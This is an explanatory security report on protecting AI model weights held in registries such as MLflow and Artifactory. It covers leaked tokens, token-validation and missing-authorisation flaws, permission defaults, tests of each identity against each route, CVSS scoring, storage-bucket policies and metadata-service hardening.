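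Researchers found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens, which gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. About two-fifths of the tokens (655) had write permission, though many of their owners probably only needed to download. Of those 655, 77 could write to an organisation's repositories. The researchers could have altered models including Meta's Llama 2. The study counted only tokens that a search could find at the time, so the true number was probably higher. The figures are now three years old, and Hugging Face has since introduced tokens with finer permissions.

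In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published a study of companies from Forbes's list of 50 leading private AI companies. It found working secrets on GitHub from 65% of the companies it examined. Wiz searched places that ordinary scans tend to miss, including old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal repositories. One company's Hugging Face token, found in a deleted copy of a repository, gave access to about 1,000 private models. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings to companies reached no one or got no reply.

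Lasso counted tokens for one service without knowing how many existed, so its numbers can't give a leak rate. Wiz had a fixed list of companies, so its 65% is a rate, but it covers secrets of every kind, many unrelated to models. Neither study shows that a thief used any of the tokens. Together they show that well-funded companies with skilled engineers leak secrets, and that a leaked token can open a private model store directly.

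A company can run the same searches on itself. Free scanning tools recognise tokens by their format, such as the "hf_" at the start of a Hugging Face token, and can block a programmer from saving code that contains one. The scan should cover the full history of each repository, because deleting a token from the current version of a file leaves it in the older ones. It should also cover employees' public personal repositories and the logs of automated jobs. When a scan finds a working token, the company should cancel it before cleaning up the code, because somebody may already have copied the token.

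### What a server has to check in a token

All of this depends on the server reading tokens correctly. Many tokens are short texts containing several statements, for example that the token belongs to a certain tester, was issued by the company's registry, permits reading one model, and expires at three o'clock. The token ends with a signature, a long number that the issuer computes from the text with a secret key. If anyone changes a letter of the text, the signature no longer matches.

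A server has to check a token's signature before trusting its statements, because anyone can write a token that claims to come from an administrator. It then has to check that it trusts the issuer, that the token has not expired, and that the token's scope (the list of what it permits) covers the request. In the summer of 2026, JFrog disclosed three flaws in Artifactory that show what happens when a server gets one of these checks wrong.

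CVE-2026-65616 let an ordinary user obtain an administrator token because Artifactory did not properly verify the signature on refresh tokens. That token carried Artifactory's own valid signature, so even a perfect signature check later on would have accepted it. OpenCVE (2026), a database of software flaws, lists the flaw with a score of 8.8. JFrog fixed it in version 7.146.27.

CVE-2026-42016 let a user exchange a token that permitted very little for one with administrator rights. Artifactory checked the old token's signature and issuer but not its scope (what it allowed the user to do). JFrog lists a single fixed version, 7.133.11, so a company on an older branch (a numbered line of releases that JFrog updates separately) has to move to a newer one.

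Artifactory has an internal "anonymous" user for visitors who haven't logged in. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-42018, Artifactory could give a stranger a token for that user even when administrators had turned anonymous access off. The token permitted little, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.5.

Attackers combined the anonymous token with the missing scope check. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) relays Wiz's account of attacks between 15 August and 8 September. The attackers requested an anonymous token without logging in and exchanged it for an administrator token. In some cases they created a new administrator account within five minutes of the first request. They also installed plugins that let them run code on the server and, in several cases, a custom backdoor (a hidden program that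 lets an intruder return).

Both flaws scored below 9.0, the CVSS threshold for a critical flaw. A company that rushes out fixes only for critical flaws would have left both in place, although together they gave a stranger full control. Token lifetimes made little difference, because an administrator account created in the first five minutes still exists after the token expires. Fixing either flaw would have stopped this attack, but with only the anonymous flaw fixed, any ordinary user, or a thief with an ordinary user's token, could still have become an administrator.

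### An exploited login flaw and the speed of patching

On 28 August 2026 JFrog disclosed a worse flaw, CVE-2026-82329. In Artifactory's default configuration, anyone who could reach the server over the network could become an administrator using this flaw alone. MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), the official record, gives it a score of 9.8. JFrog released fixed versions for six branches the same day and had already protected the servers it runs for customers.

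Attacks began three days later. One victim on the first day was OpenInfra Europe, part of a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. Zorz (2026), in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*, reports that the organisation discovered the breach only on 15 September, when a legitimate user could not get in. OpenInfra Europe told everyone who had downloaded files from the server since 28 August to stop using them. No public account of the Artifactory attacks mentions stolen model weights, but an administrator can download anything on the server, and OpenInfra Europe did not yet know the full extent of the damage.

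A working exploit became public on 1 September. The next day, the network company Fastly counted about 406,000 attempts to use the flaw across its platform, according to The Hacker News. Many were presumably aimed at servers that had the fix or didn't run Artifactory. Also on 2 September, the US agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue, the list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies until 5 September to deal with it.

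Many companies were slower to install the fixes. *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) gives Wiz's figures for the Artifactory servers that Wiz scanned. Two weeks after the fix for CVE-2026-82329, 49% of servers were still vulnerable to it. The missing scope check was still present in 59% of servers after six weeks, and the anonymous-token flaw in 62% after a month. If companies fixed CVE-2026-82329 on a constant share of the remaining servers each day, about 86% were still vulnerable when the attacks began on the third day. Not all of these could be reached from the internet, since some companies keep Artifactory on a private network.

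The KEV catalogue is a poor signal to wait for before upgrading. CISA listed the two combined flaws on 11 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), almost four weeks after the first attacks that Wiz saw. A company that upgraded only then might have installed the fix on a server where an intruder already had an account. Upgrading does not remove such accounts, so an administrator who patches late should also look for unfamiliar administrators, tokens and plugins, and remove any that an intruder created.

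Old versions are harder to fix because the servers running them have to move to a supported branch, which is more work than installing a patch. JFrog supports each branch for 18 months. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) points out that branches 7.104 and older appear in neither JFrog's list of affected versions nor its list of fixed ones. The official record counts every version before 7.111.21 as vulnerable, and accepting that is more prudent than assuming the unlisted branches are safe.

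A target of patching within a month would have been far too slow for the example company. It needs someone who receives the supplier's security notices and has the authority to upgrade the registry the same day, or to disconnect it until the upgrade is ready. JFrog also published a temporary workaround for administrators who could not upgrade quickly, which was to add an extra secret key to the configuration. While the registry is disconnected, production machines that have already loaded the model can keep answering customers, and they need the registry again only when they restart or when the company releases a new version.

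A company that paid JFrog to host its registry would have avoided this rush to upgrade, because hosted customers had nothing to install. But it would also have put its weights on another company's machines, as Fireworks' customers had done. The hosted service is probably still the safer choice for a company with no one to handle an urgent upgrade on a Friday such as 28 August. A company with a capable security team can keep the registry on a private network, which an outsider would have to get into before trying a flaw like this one.

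## Checking permission on every request to download, delete or overwrite

After a registry authenticates a requester, it still has to check permission for every request, because permission to read a model doesn't imply permission to delete it.

MLflow makes these decisions with roles, which Watanabe (2026) announced in June in *MLflow 3.13.0*. Before that, according to MLflow, administrators granted permissions one resource at a time and had no central place to manage them. A role is a named list of grants that an administrator can give to any number of users. Each grant sets a permission level for either one resource, such as a registered model or an experiment, or every resource of a given type.

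| Level | Download | Add versions or move an alias | Delete | Give others access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | Yes | No | No | No |
| USE | Yes | No | No | No |
| EDIT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MANAGE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DENY | No | No | No | No |

The USE permission lets someone call a hosted model through MLflow without changing its settings, but it gives no more access to the weights than READ does.

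Every MLflow permission level that allows changes also allows reading, so no level lets a user upload without also being able to download. A training job that only adds new versions still needs EDIT, and a thief who takes over the job can download the old versions too. EDIT also lets the job move the "champion" alias, which a training job has no reason to do.

### How MLflow combines grants

One user can have several roles, and the grants in them may conflict. MLflow settles each request in this order:

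1. If the user is an administrator of the whole server, MLflow allows the request.
2. If the user manages the workspace, MLflow allows the request. A workspace is a separate set of models and experiments with its own roles, and a server has only one unless an administrator turns on more.
3. If the request concerns something inside a larger resource, such as a version inside a registered model, the user needs at least READ on the larger resource.
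4. MLflow gathers the grants from all the user's roles. DENY beats any other grant on the same resource, and otherwise the highest level counts.
5. If the user has a grant that covers versions specifically, that grant decides what the user can do with a version, even if the grant on the model is higher. Without one, the grant on the model decides.
6. If the result is lower than the server's default permission, MLflow raises it to the default, unless the result is DENY.

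The default permission is READ, so testers given a role that lists a single model can still download all the others. Roles can add to the default, but only DENY can reduce it.

MLflow introduced DENY in version 3.17. It is useful for exceptions, such as letting someone edit every experiment except one. However, it has no effect on people who manage the workspace, because MLflow approves their requests before checking for a DENY. On a server with a single workspace, those people control every model. A DENY also applies only to the type of resource it names. If an administrator denies a tester the registered model "assistant" but not the experiment that produced it, the tester may still be able to download the same files from the experiment.

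Grants specifically for versions also date from 3.17. They apply to all versions or none, so an administrator can't hide one version of "assistant" from people who can read the others. An unreleased version that fewer people should see needs its own registered name and its own experiment.

### The example company before and after it changes the default

Suppose one of the example company's 40 registry users is the administrator, five are training engineers who need the weights, and the other 34 don't need them. One of the five engineers created both "assistant" and the experiment it came from, so MLflow automatically gave that engineer MANAGE permission on both.

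Three programs also have accounts. The training job adds versions, and a release job moves "champion" when the deployment team starts it, so the company has given both jobs EDIT permission. The production machines only download versions.

| Who is asking | Default READ | Default NO_PERMISSIONS |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Everything | Everything |
| Engineer who created "assistant" | Everything | Everything |
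| Four other engineers | Download | Download, through a new role |
| 34 other users | Download | Nothing |
| Training job and release job | Download, add versions, move "champion" | The same |
| Production machines | Download | Download, through the new role |

Changing one setting lets only six people download the weights, instead of 40. The new role needs READ on the registered model for the model's record, and READ on the experiment for its files.

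On version 3.17 or later, the company could instead keep the default and give the 34 users a DENY. That would be more fragile, because somebody would have to add a DENY for every new employee and every new model, and forgetting one would expose the weights without causing any visible problem. When the default is no permission, a colleague notices a forgotten grant because their download fails.

The six people still have more power than they need. The engineer with MANAGE can delete "assistant" or give a friend access to it without asking the administrator. The administrator could reduce the engineer's permission to EDIT once the model exists. The training job can still move the "champion" alias. Giving the job READ on the model and EDIT on versions might prevent this, but the company should test whether MLflow treats moving an alias as a change to the model or to a version.

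MLflow's default permission is set in a configuration file inside its installation, so reinstalling MLflow can reset the permission to READ. It is safer for an administrator to keep the file somewhere else and point the server to it.

Turning on multiple workspaces has a similar effect to changing the default, because MLflow then denies access to users who have no grant in a workspace unless an administrator chooses otherwise. But MLflow creates a role called "user" in each new workspace, and according to MLflow's description, members of this role can read everything there. If a company puts all its staff and models in one new workspace and gives the staff this role, every employee can still read every model. The 140 GB model should be in a workspace that only the people who need the model can enter.

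### Downloading without permission

Permissions only protect model files if the server checks them. CVE-2026-33866, a flaw in MLflow, let any signed-in user with an ordinary account download model files from an experiment they had no permission to read. MLflow's web pages used a separate route to download saved artifacts, and the server didn't check the user's permission for the experiment on that route. *CVE-2026-33865* (2026), an advisory from Poland's national computer security team, CERT Polska, covers this flaw and another, and thanks Sławomir Zakrzewski of the security company AFINE for the report.

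The flaw is in every version up to 3.10.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, lists 3.11.0rc0, a trial release, as the first fixed version. A company that avoids trial releases could install 3.11.1, which *pypi mlflow 3.11.1* describes as a release with several major features.

This flaw mattered mainly to companies that had restricted the default permission, since the original default already let all users download everything. If the example company had set the default to no permission on version 3.10.1, the 34 excluded users could still have downloaded the weights, and the administrator would have had good reason to think they couldn't.

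In August 2026, MLflow's maintainers disclosed another way to reach the same files. A user who creates a model version can name an existing training run as its source. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026), MLflow checked that the file path was inside that run's folder, but didn't check whether the user had permission to read the run. Any user could create a model version that pointed to a colleague's files and download them through it. MLflow 3.15.0 fixes this. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148* reproduces part of the patch, which requires READ permission on any run or model named in the request.

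Roles arrived in 3.13.0, after the fix for CVE-2026-33866 but before the fix for CVE-2026-69148. On 3.13 and 3.14, any signed-in user could therefore get around a company's roles, even if the company had set them up carefully.

### Deleting with permission only to edit

MLflow's EDIT permission is supposed to let users change artifacts but not delete them. Until early 2024, MLflow didn't enforce this limit (CVE-2024-4263). GitHub's *MLflow allows low privilege users to delete any artifact* (2024) describes how a user with only EDIT permission on an experiment could delete a folder of files, because the server didn't properly check deletion requests.

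In the example company, few people would have EDIT permission, but the training job has it too. An intruder on a training machine could therefore have deleted every earlier version of the model, as well as the one in progress.

GitHub's advisory and GitLab list the fix in version 2.10.1, while OSV's *BIT-mlflow-2024-4263*, which takes its data from the software packager Bitnami, lists it in 2.12.1. Anyone still running a version older than 2.12.1 should assume it is vulnerable, and has other reasons to upgrade.

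### Overwriting through the upload route for large files

CVE-2026-2651 is a missing permission check on MLflow's routes for multipart upload, which clients use to send large files in pieces. A signed-in user could use these routes to overwrite another user's files, even with no permission on that user's experiment. The flaw applies when the tracking server handles artifacts itself, as it does by default.

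This route matters most for the 140 GB model, because nobody uploads a file that size in one piece. An administrator who tested permissions with a small file might have used the ordinary upload route and found nothing wrong.

The official record contradicts itself about which versions have the flaw. MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) describes it as present up to 3.10.1.dev0 and fixed in 3.10.0. Both can't be true, because a development version numbered 3.10.1.dev0 comes after 3.10.0. Other databases have resolved the contradiction in different ways:

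| Source | Last version with the flaw | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's description | 3.10.1.dev0 | 3.10.0 |
| Snyk | Before 3.10.0 | 3.10.0 |
| OSV | 3.10.1 | The code change that MITRE links to |
| GitLab | Before 3.11.0-rc.1 | 3.11.0-rc.1 |

Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.10.0)* (2026) advises upgrading to 3.10.0 or higher, but OSV's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) both count 3.10.1 as vulnerable. A company that follows Snyk's advice could therefore stay on 3.10.1 and get no warning from Snyk's scanner for flawed packages.

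GitLab and OSV are probably right. Their ranges fit the mention of 3.10.1.dev0, but Snyk's doesn't explain it. Wrongly trusting GitLab and OSV would also do much less harm, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary upgrade. Anyone who needs to be certain about a particular installation can check whether it contains the code change that MITRE links to.

Versions 3.15.0 and later fix all the flaws above. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* dates version 3.18.0 to 4 November 2026, so a company that wants to use DENY can get it and the fixes in one upgrade.

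### Why missing checks keep appearing

MLflow's code contains a list that matches routes to permission checks. When a request arrives, the server looks up its route in the list and runs the matching check. If a programmer adds a route but forgets to list it, the server runs no check, and any signed-in user can use the route.

MLflow has repeatedly left routes off the list. Corgea's *MLflow authenticated users can enumerate any registered model versions* describes a search route that was missing up to version 3.9.0, which let any user see every version of every model. Vulners' *CVE-2026-3198* names three more routes missing in 3.9.0, which list the gateway's secrets, endpoints and model definitions. OSV's *MLflow* (2026) describes a missing route that records which datasets went into a training run. The flaw arrived in version 3.13.0, along with the new role system, and let any signed-in user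 add false records to a colleague's run until it was fixed in 3.15.0.

A forgotten permission check is hard to notice because the feature still works. The programmer and reviewers try it and get the answer they expect. Only someone who deliberately sends a request that should fail will find the mistake.

With so many routes, an occasional missed check is close to inevitable. MLflow's documentation lists the required permission for nearly 100 combinations of route and method. If programmers forgot the check for one in 50, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 100 had no check would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The list omits the routes that transfer or delete the artifact files themselves, so an administrator can't rely on it to find the routes that matter most.

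Setting the default permission to none doesn't protect routes where developers forgot to add a permission check. The default applies only when a check runs and finds no grant for the user. GitLab lists a flaw of this kind, in which users with no permission on an experiment could still read its trace information.

The server can instead refuse every request to a route that has no permission check. A programmer who forgets to add one then finds that the new feature doesn't work for anybody, and fixes it before release. The mistake is just as likely, but it causes an error message instead of a leak. Legitimate features sometimes break, particularly after an upgrade, and somebody has to be available to repair them, but this seems clearly worth it for a server that holds a company's weights.

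A company can add such a rule without waiting for MLflow to do so. MLflow accepts plugins that run their own check before each request, and a plugin could refuse any route not on an approved list. A reverse proxy in front of the server could do the same. The list has to include the separate addresses that MLflow's web interface uses, or the interface will stop working.

Refusing by default would probably have stopped a flaw like CVE-2026-33866, where the route had no permission check. But it doesn't ensure that a check covers the right resources, so it would not have stopped CVE-2026-69148. Creating a model version required permission on the registered model, which the attacker had because they owned the model, but the server did not check permission on the run that the version pointed to.

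### Test every identity against every route

An administrator can find both kinds of mistake by sending requests that should fail. The test needs an account for each kind of user and a dummy model containing a small file. It should never use the real model, because a deletion request that wrongly succeeds would delete it.

This table shows the expected responses for the example company after it changes the default. As in the test without a password, 401 means a failed login and 403 means a lack of permission.

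| Request concerning the dummy model | No login | Tester with no role | Production machine (READ) | Training job (EDIT) | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model's record | 401 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Download the file through the experiment | 401 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Download the file through the registered model | 401 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
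| Replace the file with an ordinary upload | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Replace the file with a multipart upload | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move the "champion" alias | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete the file | 401 | 403 | 403 | 403 | Allowed |
| Delete a version | 401 | 403 | 403 | 403 | Allowed |
| Create a version of the user's own model from the dummy's training run | 401 | 403 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
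| Search for models | 401 | Allowed, but the dummy is absent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Several of these requests would have succeeded on older versions because of the flaws described above. The tester's download and the multipart upload would have worked on 3.10.1. Before the 2024 fix, the training job could have deleted the file, and creating a version from the dummy's run would have worked until 3.15.0.

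The administrator's column shows whether the requests themselves are correct. If the administrator also gets an error, the address is probably wrong, and the tester's refusal proves nothing. For the same reason, a 404, which means the server found nothing at that address, doesn't count as a refusal.

MLflow lets every signed-in user search, then removes the results that the user has no permission to read. The response code is the same whether or not this filter works, so for the search row, a person or a script has to read the results.

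Tests should try each download and upload through both the addresses that scripts use and the ones that the web pages use. CVE-2026-33866 was on a web-page route, so testing only the scripts' addresses would have missed it.

With ten requests and five identities, the table has 50 answers. A script can collect them in a few seconds, so the company can run the test after every upgrade and every change to a role. After an upgrade, the company should also compare the new version's routes with the old version's and add a row for each new route that handles models or files. According to ZeroPath, which makes security-testing software, MLflow's maintainers added similar tests when they closed the job routes that had needed no login. Those tests check that requests without credentials get a 401 response.

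A clean result means the server responded correctly to these 50 requests. The test doesn't cover routes that nobody thought to include, so it works best alongside a rule that denies requests to unknown routes.

### Why a flaw that exposes the weights scores 4.3

CVE-2026-33866 could expose the example company's main asset, yet its severity is rated only medium. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) lists scores of 4.3 out of 10 under version 3 of the CVSS scale and 5.3 under version 4. NVD's *CVE-2026-33866 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, has no score of its own and repeats the 5.3 from CERT Polska.

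The score depends heavily on one judgement. CVSS 3.1 adds a number for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a number for its impact, and rounds up. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), from Croatia's national computer security team, gives 2.8 for ease of exploitation and 1.4 for impact. The impact is low because the assessor rated the loss of confidentiality as "Low", which CVSS counts as 0.22. For a flaw that only exposes information, the formula multiplies this by 6.42:

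- With confidentiality "Low": 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, for a score of 4.3.
- With confidentiality "High": 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, for a score of 6.5.

In CVSS, "Low" means a limited loss, or one where the attacker can't control what leaks. "High" means a total loss, or the exposure of only some information if the harm is direct and serious. "Low" seems fair for a server full of classroom exercises, but it is very hard to defend for one that holds 140 GB of proprietary weights. The assessor had to choose one value for everyone who runs MLflow without knowing what each of them keeps on it.

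Other assessors have made different choices about similar flaws, which makes the scores a poor guide to what to fix first:

| Flaw | What a signed-in user could do | CVSS 3 score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33866 | Download files from a closed experiment | 4.3 |
| CVE-2024-4263 | Delete files with only EDIT | 5.4 |
| CVE-2026-2734 | List the versions of every model | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-69148 | Download files through a new model version | 7.1 |
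| CVE-2026-2651 | Overwrite other users' files | 9.0 |

A flaw that only reveals a list of model versions has a higher severity score than one that lets an attacker download the models. CVE-2026-69148 lets an attacker read much the same files as CVE-2026-33866, but its score is 2.8 points higher, mostly because its assessor rated the loss of confidentiality as "High".

Suppose the example company fixes flaws within a week if they score 7 or more, but leaves medium ones for 90 days. It would fix CVE-2026-69148 in the first week and leave the weights exposed through CVE-2026-33866 for almost three more months.

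CVSS lets a company adjust a score to its own circumstances. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) prints the full string of CVSS 4 values, with all the fields for these adjustments undefined, as is usual in published scores. Under CVSS 3.1, if the company rates the loss of confidentiality as "High" and marks confidentiality as especially important to it, the formula multiplies 0.56 by 1.5. The score becomes 8.3, and the company's own rule would require a fix within a week.

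Few companies have time to recalculate every score. A simpler rule is to treat any flaw in registry software as urgent if it lets someone read, change or delete an artifact without permission, whatever its score. These flaws are fairly easy to find because flaw databases label them by type. CVE-2026-33866, CVE-2026-2651 and CVE-2026-69148 are all labelled CWE-862, for missing authorisation. Searching for that label will miss some flaws that also expose the weights, such as one that lets an attacker forge an administrator token, which would have a different label.

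### How other registries divide the permissions

Registries can divide these rights differently from MLflow, so a company choosing one should check whether the registry can limit each job to the rights that job needs.

| Action | MLflow | Hugging Face | Amazon SageMaker | Artifactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | READ | Read | A separate permission | Read |
| Add a new file | EDIT | Write | A separate permission | Deploy |
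| Replace an existing file | EDIT | Write | Same as adding a file | Delete/Overwrite |
| Delete | MANAGE | Write | A separate permission | Delete/Overwrite |

Hugging Face's roles for members of an organisation are the broadest of these. Someone with the write role can change or delete any of the organisation's repositories. The contributor role suits a training job better because it allows changes only to repositories the account itself created. Paid plans let an organisation restrict roles to a group of repositories.

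The managed version of MLflow in Amazon's SageMaker service uses IAM, the company's general permission system, for authorisation, according to HKU SPACE's *Scaling MLflow for enterprise AI*, a copy of a post by Amazon. IAM refuses any action that no rule allows. It has separate permissions for adding a version, moving an alias and deleting a version, so the example company could let its training job add versions without letting it move the "champion" alias. Unlike MLflow's DENY, an explicit refusal in IAM also applies to administrators, although an administrator can usually remove it. Controlling access this precisely requires much longer rules, which somebody has to write and maintain.

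Artifactory uses one permission for both overwriting and deleting files, and a separate one, deploy, for uploading them. A training job with only the deploy permission can add new files but can't replace existing ones. This division makes sense for weights, because a finished version should never change and overwriting a file destroys the original just as deleting it does.

Some products separate the right to use models from the right to grant access to them. In the registry from Cloudera, a data software company, only administrators can create or delete a registry and grant access to it. In MLflow, anyone who creates a model can share it. At the example company, both the administrator and the engineer who created "assistant" can therefore let others download it, so the administrator should regularly check the list of people who have access.

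## Closing the routes around the registry: storage, cloud credentials and connected machines

MLflow's permissions don't cover the storage bucket, so the permission test could return 50 correct answers even if a tester can copy the model directly from the bucket.

Suppose the example company has changed MLflow's default permission, so only six people can download the weights through the registry. MLflow's permission settings don't show the other routes to the weights. In its first year, the company ran MLflow with direct bucket access. It later switched to sending files through the server but never cancelled the old storage keys, so all 40 users still have one that can read and write the bucket. Engineers sometimes share files through links that last a week. The 20 testers can start evaluation jobs. These jobs run under the same service identity as the training job and the production machines,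 and that identity can use every bucket the company owns. Two people administer the cloud account.

### Rights on the bucket itself

The quickest improvement is to revoke the 40 storage keys, which forces people to download through MLflow, where the roles apply. The company's old experiments still use the direct route, so scripts that read them will break. MLflow's documentation recommends creating new experiments after this change. The company would have to upload any old model it still needs to a new experiment, which is slow for 140 GB but requires no retraining.

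Some people may have access without one of these keys, through a policy attached to either the bucket or their own cloud account. Account policies are easier to overlook because they often cover every bucket at once. An engineer who received full storage access two years ago to fix a billing report can still read the weights, even though the bucket's policy doesn't mention them.

The administrator can deal with these forgotten permissions by adding a rule to the bucket that denies access to everyone except the MLflow server's identity and the two cloud administrators. The rule overrides any permission in an account policy, though anyone who can edit the bucket's policy can remove it. The main drawback is that a badly written rule can also lock out the server, and then no production machine can fetch the model.

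Separate buckets limit the damage from such mistakes. If one bucket holds both weights and test results, a tester who needs last week's results may get access to the weights too. The example company could give each of its three teams its own bucket and each team's jobs their own service identity. A mistake with the testing team's bucket would then expose test results but not weights. AWS's *Permissions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, similarly describes separate roles for training jobs and for hosted models.

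But if one MLflow server serves all three teams, its identity still needs access to all three buckets. A separate server for the weights would remove that weakness, but the company would have to run and patch two servers. For 40 users, one server with three buckets is probably enough.

The company should also make sure that it owns the bucket it uses. Bucket names are unique across all of a provider's customers, so a stranger can claim a name before the company does, or after the company deletes its own bucket. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) found this problem in the Python toolkit for Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. If a user uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the toolkit generated a predictable name and checked whether that bucket existed, but not who owned it. A stranger who had already created the bucket would have received the model and could have replaced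 it. Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, and Google completed the fix in 1.148.0, released in April 2026.

MLflow has a setting that prevents this on S3. The administrator enters the AWS account number that should own the bucket, and Amazon refuses any request if a different account owns it. Companies that run MLflow themselves have to turn this on with one line of configuration, while AWS's *CreateMlflowTrackingServer* lists it as on by default in Amazon's managed MLflow. Another setting rejects new model versions whose source address doesn't match an approved pattern, such as the company's own bucket. It checks versions only when someone creates them, so an administrator has to look for older ones that already point elsewhere.

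### Links that carry their own permission

Someone may have a link that opens the bucket even if no person has an account with access to it. When Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, they gave readers a particularly powerful link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token. A SAS link works like a presigned link, but its creator can choose how many files it covers, what the holder can do with them and when it expires.

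The researchers' token gave full control over the entire storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 TB of private data besides the models. This included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal chat messages.

Anyone with the link could also delete or overwrite files. Microsoft had meant the models to be public, so copying them did no harm, but loading a file in their format can run code. A stranger could have replaced the models with files that ran malicious code on the machine of every researcher who followed Microsoft's instructions. Wiz does not report that anyone did this.

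The link was public for almost three years. Researchers first posted it in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended it to October 2051, presumably because downloads had stopped working and they didn't want that to happen again. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later.

An administrator would have had trouble finding the token, because the storage account appeared private in Azure. The researchers had used an "account SAS", a token that the user's own computer signs with the storage account's key, so Azure has no record of it. To cancel one of these tokens, an administrator has to replace the account's key, which also cancels every other token signed with it.

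Azure has safer alternatives. A user delegation SAS is tied to its creator's identity and lasts at most seven days. Tokens linked to a stored access policy can last longer, but an administrator can revoke them centrally. Wiz also recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account. This would probably have helped Microsoft most. Strangers could still have used the token to overwrite the public models, but they could not have read the private data.

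Presigned links on S3 are narrower because each one allows one kind of request for one file. If the company stores its model as 28 files of 5 GB each, someone who finds a single link in a chat channel can download only one of those files. MLflow's links expire after five minutes by default, so they would also have to use it quickly. However, a short expiry doesn't stop a thief who can log in and request new links.

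Links that expire after five minutes will occasionally cause a download to fail. Amazon checks the expiry time when a request begins, so a slow download can continue past the five minutes, but if the connection drops after that, the client needs a new link. This should rarely matter in an office, where a 5 GB file takes 40 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. On a home connection of 50 megabits per second, the same file takes over 13 minutes. The company should still replace its week-long links, because asking for another link is a minor nuisance.

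An administrator can make MLflow use presigned links for all model transfers. The server then rejects requests to transfer files through it, and people with old client software have to upgrade. The server still needs its storage permissions, because a link works only if the identity that signed it can read the file.

### The server's cloud credentials

On Amazon's cloud, an MLflow server can get temporary storage credentials from the metadata service, which has a fixed address that only software on the same machine can reach. An attacker who can make the server send a request to that address and return the reply also gets the credentials. Making a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

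In August 2026, attackers used an SSRF flaw in MLflow, CVE-2026-64849, to steal cloud credentials. The flaw was in webhooks, messages that MLflow sends to a web address when something changes in the registry. A user can test a webhook and see the reply. MLflow checked the address the user entered, but followed redirects from it without checking where they led. An attacker could therefore redirect MLflow to the metadata service and read its reply.

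OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) lists MLflow versions from 3.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.15.0 as vulnerable. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and already named the fixed version when it was published on 17 August. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the security company watchTowr saw attacks on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 19 August and gave federal agencies until 2 September to fix it. An agency that waited until the deadline would have left its server vulnerable for 16 days after MITRE published its record.

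MLflow accepts connections only from its own machine until an administrator opens it to the network. If the open server had no login, anyone who could reach it could exploit the flaw. If MLflow's built-in login was on, an attacker needed a valid username and password. OpenCVE's record, which made this clear only after a revision in November, lists no other required permission, so a tester's stolen password would probably have been enough. Even if that tester had no access to any model in MLflow, the thief could have obtained the server's own credentials and used them to read every model in the bucket.

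MLflow had already fixed a similar flaw in the same feature. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), versions before 3.9.0 didn't check webhook addresses, so a signed-in user could enter an internal one directly. The added protection, which SecurityWeek dates to 3.10.0 instead, missed redirects. Miggo, a security company, says version 3.15.0 checks the address of every connection the server makes. This is sounder because it tests where the request actually goes.

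#### Hardening the metadata service

A company can also protect the credentials in case its software has another SSRF flaw. The original version of Amazon's metadata service answers a single ordinary request. A newer version, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a secret token by sending a PUT request, a type that websites rarely use, and to include the token in every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that this protects against the vast majority of the SSRF flaws that Amazon analysed.

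Requiring IMDSv2 would probably have protected the credentials from CVE-2026-64849. A webhook is a POST request, and an attacker who controls only its destination can't change it to the PUT request needed to get a token, or add a token to it. IMDSv2 also doesn't issue tokens for requests with a header that proxies normally add, which helps if someone has misconfigured a proxy in front of MLflow. The flaw could still have let an attacker read from other internal services, so the company would also have needed the upgrade.

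Many machines accept both versions of the Instance Metadata Service. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains that Amazon requires the new version only if the machine's launch settings, the account's defaults or the system image specify it. AWS's *IMDSv2* lists Amazon Linux 2023 as one such image. Changing the account's default doesn't affect existing machines, so an MLflow server from 2024 may still accept the old version after the company believes it has fixed the problem. The administrator should check the server's own setting.

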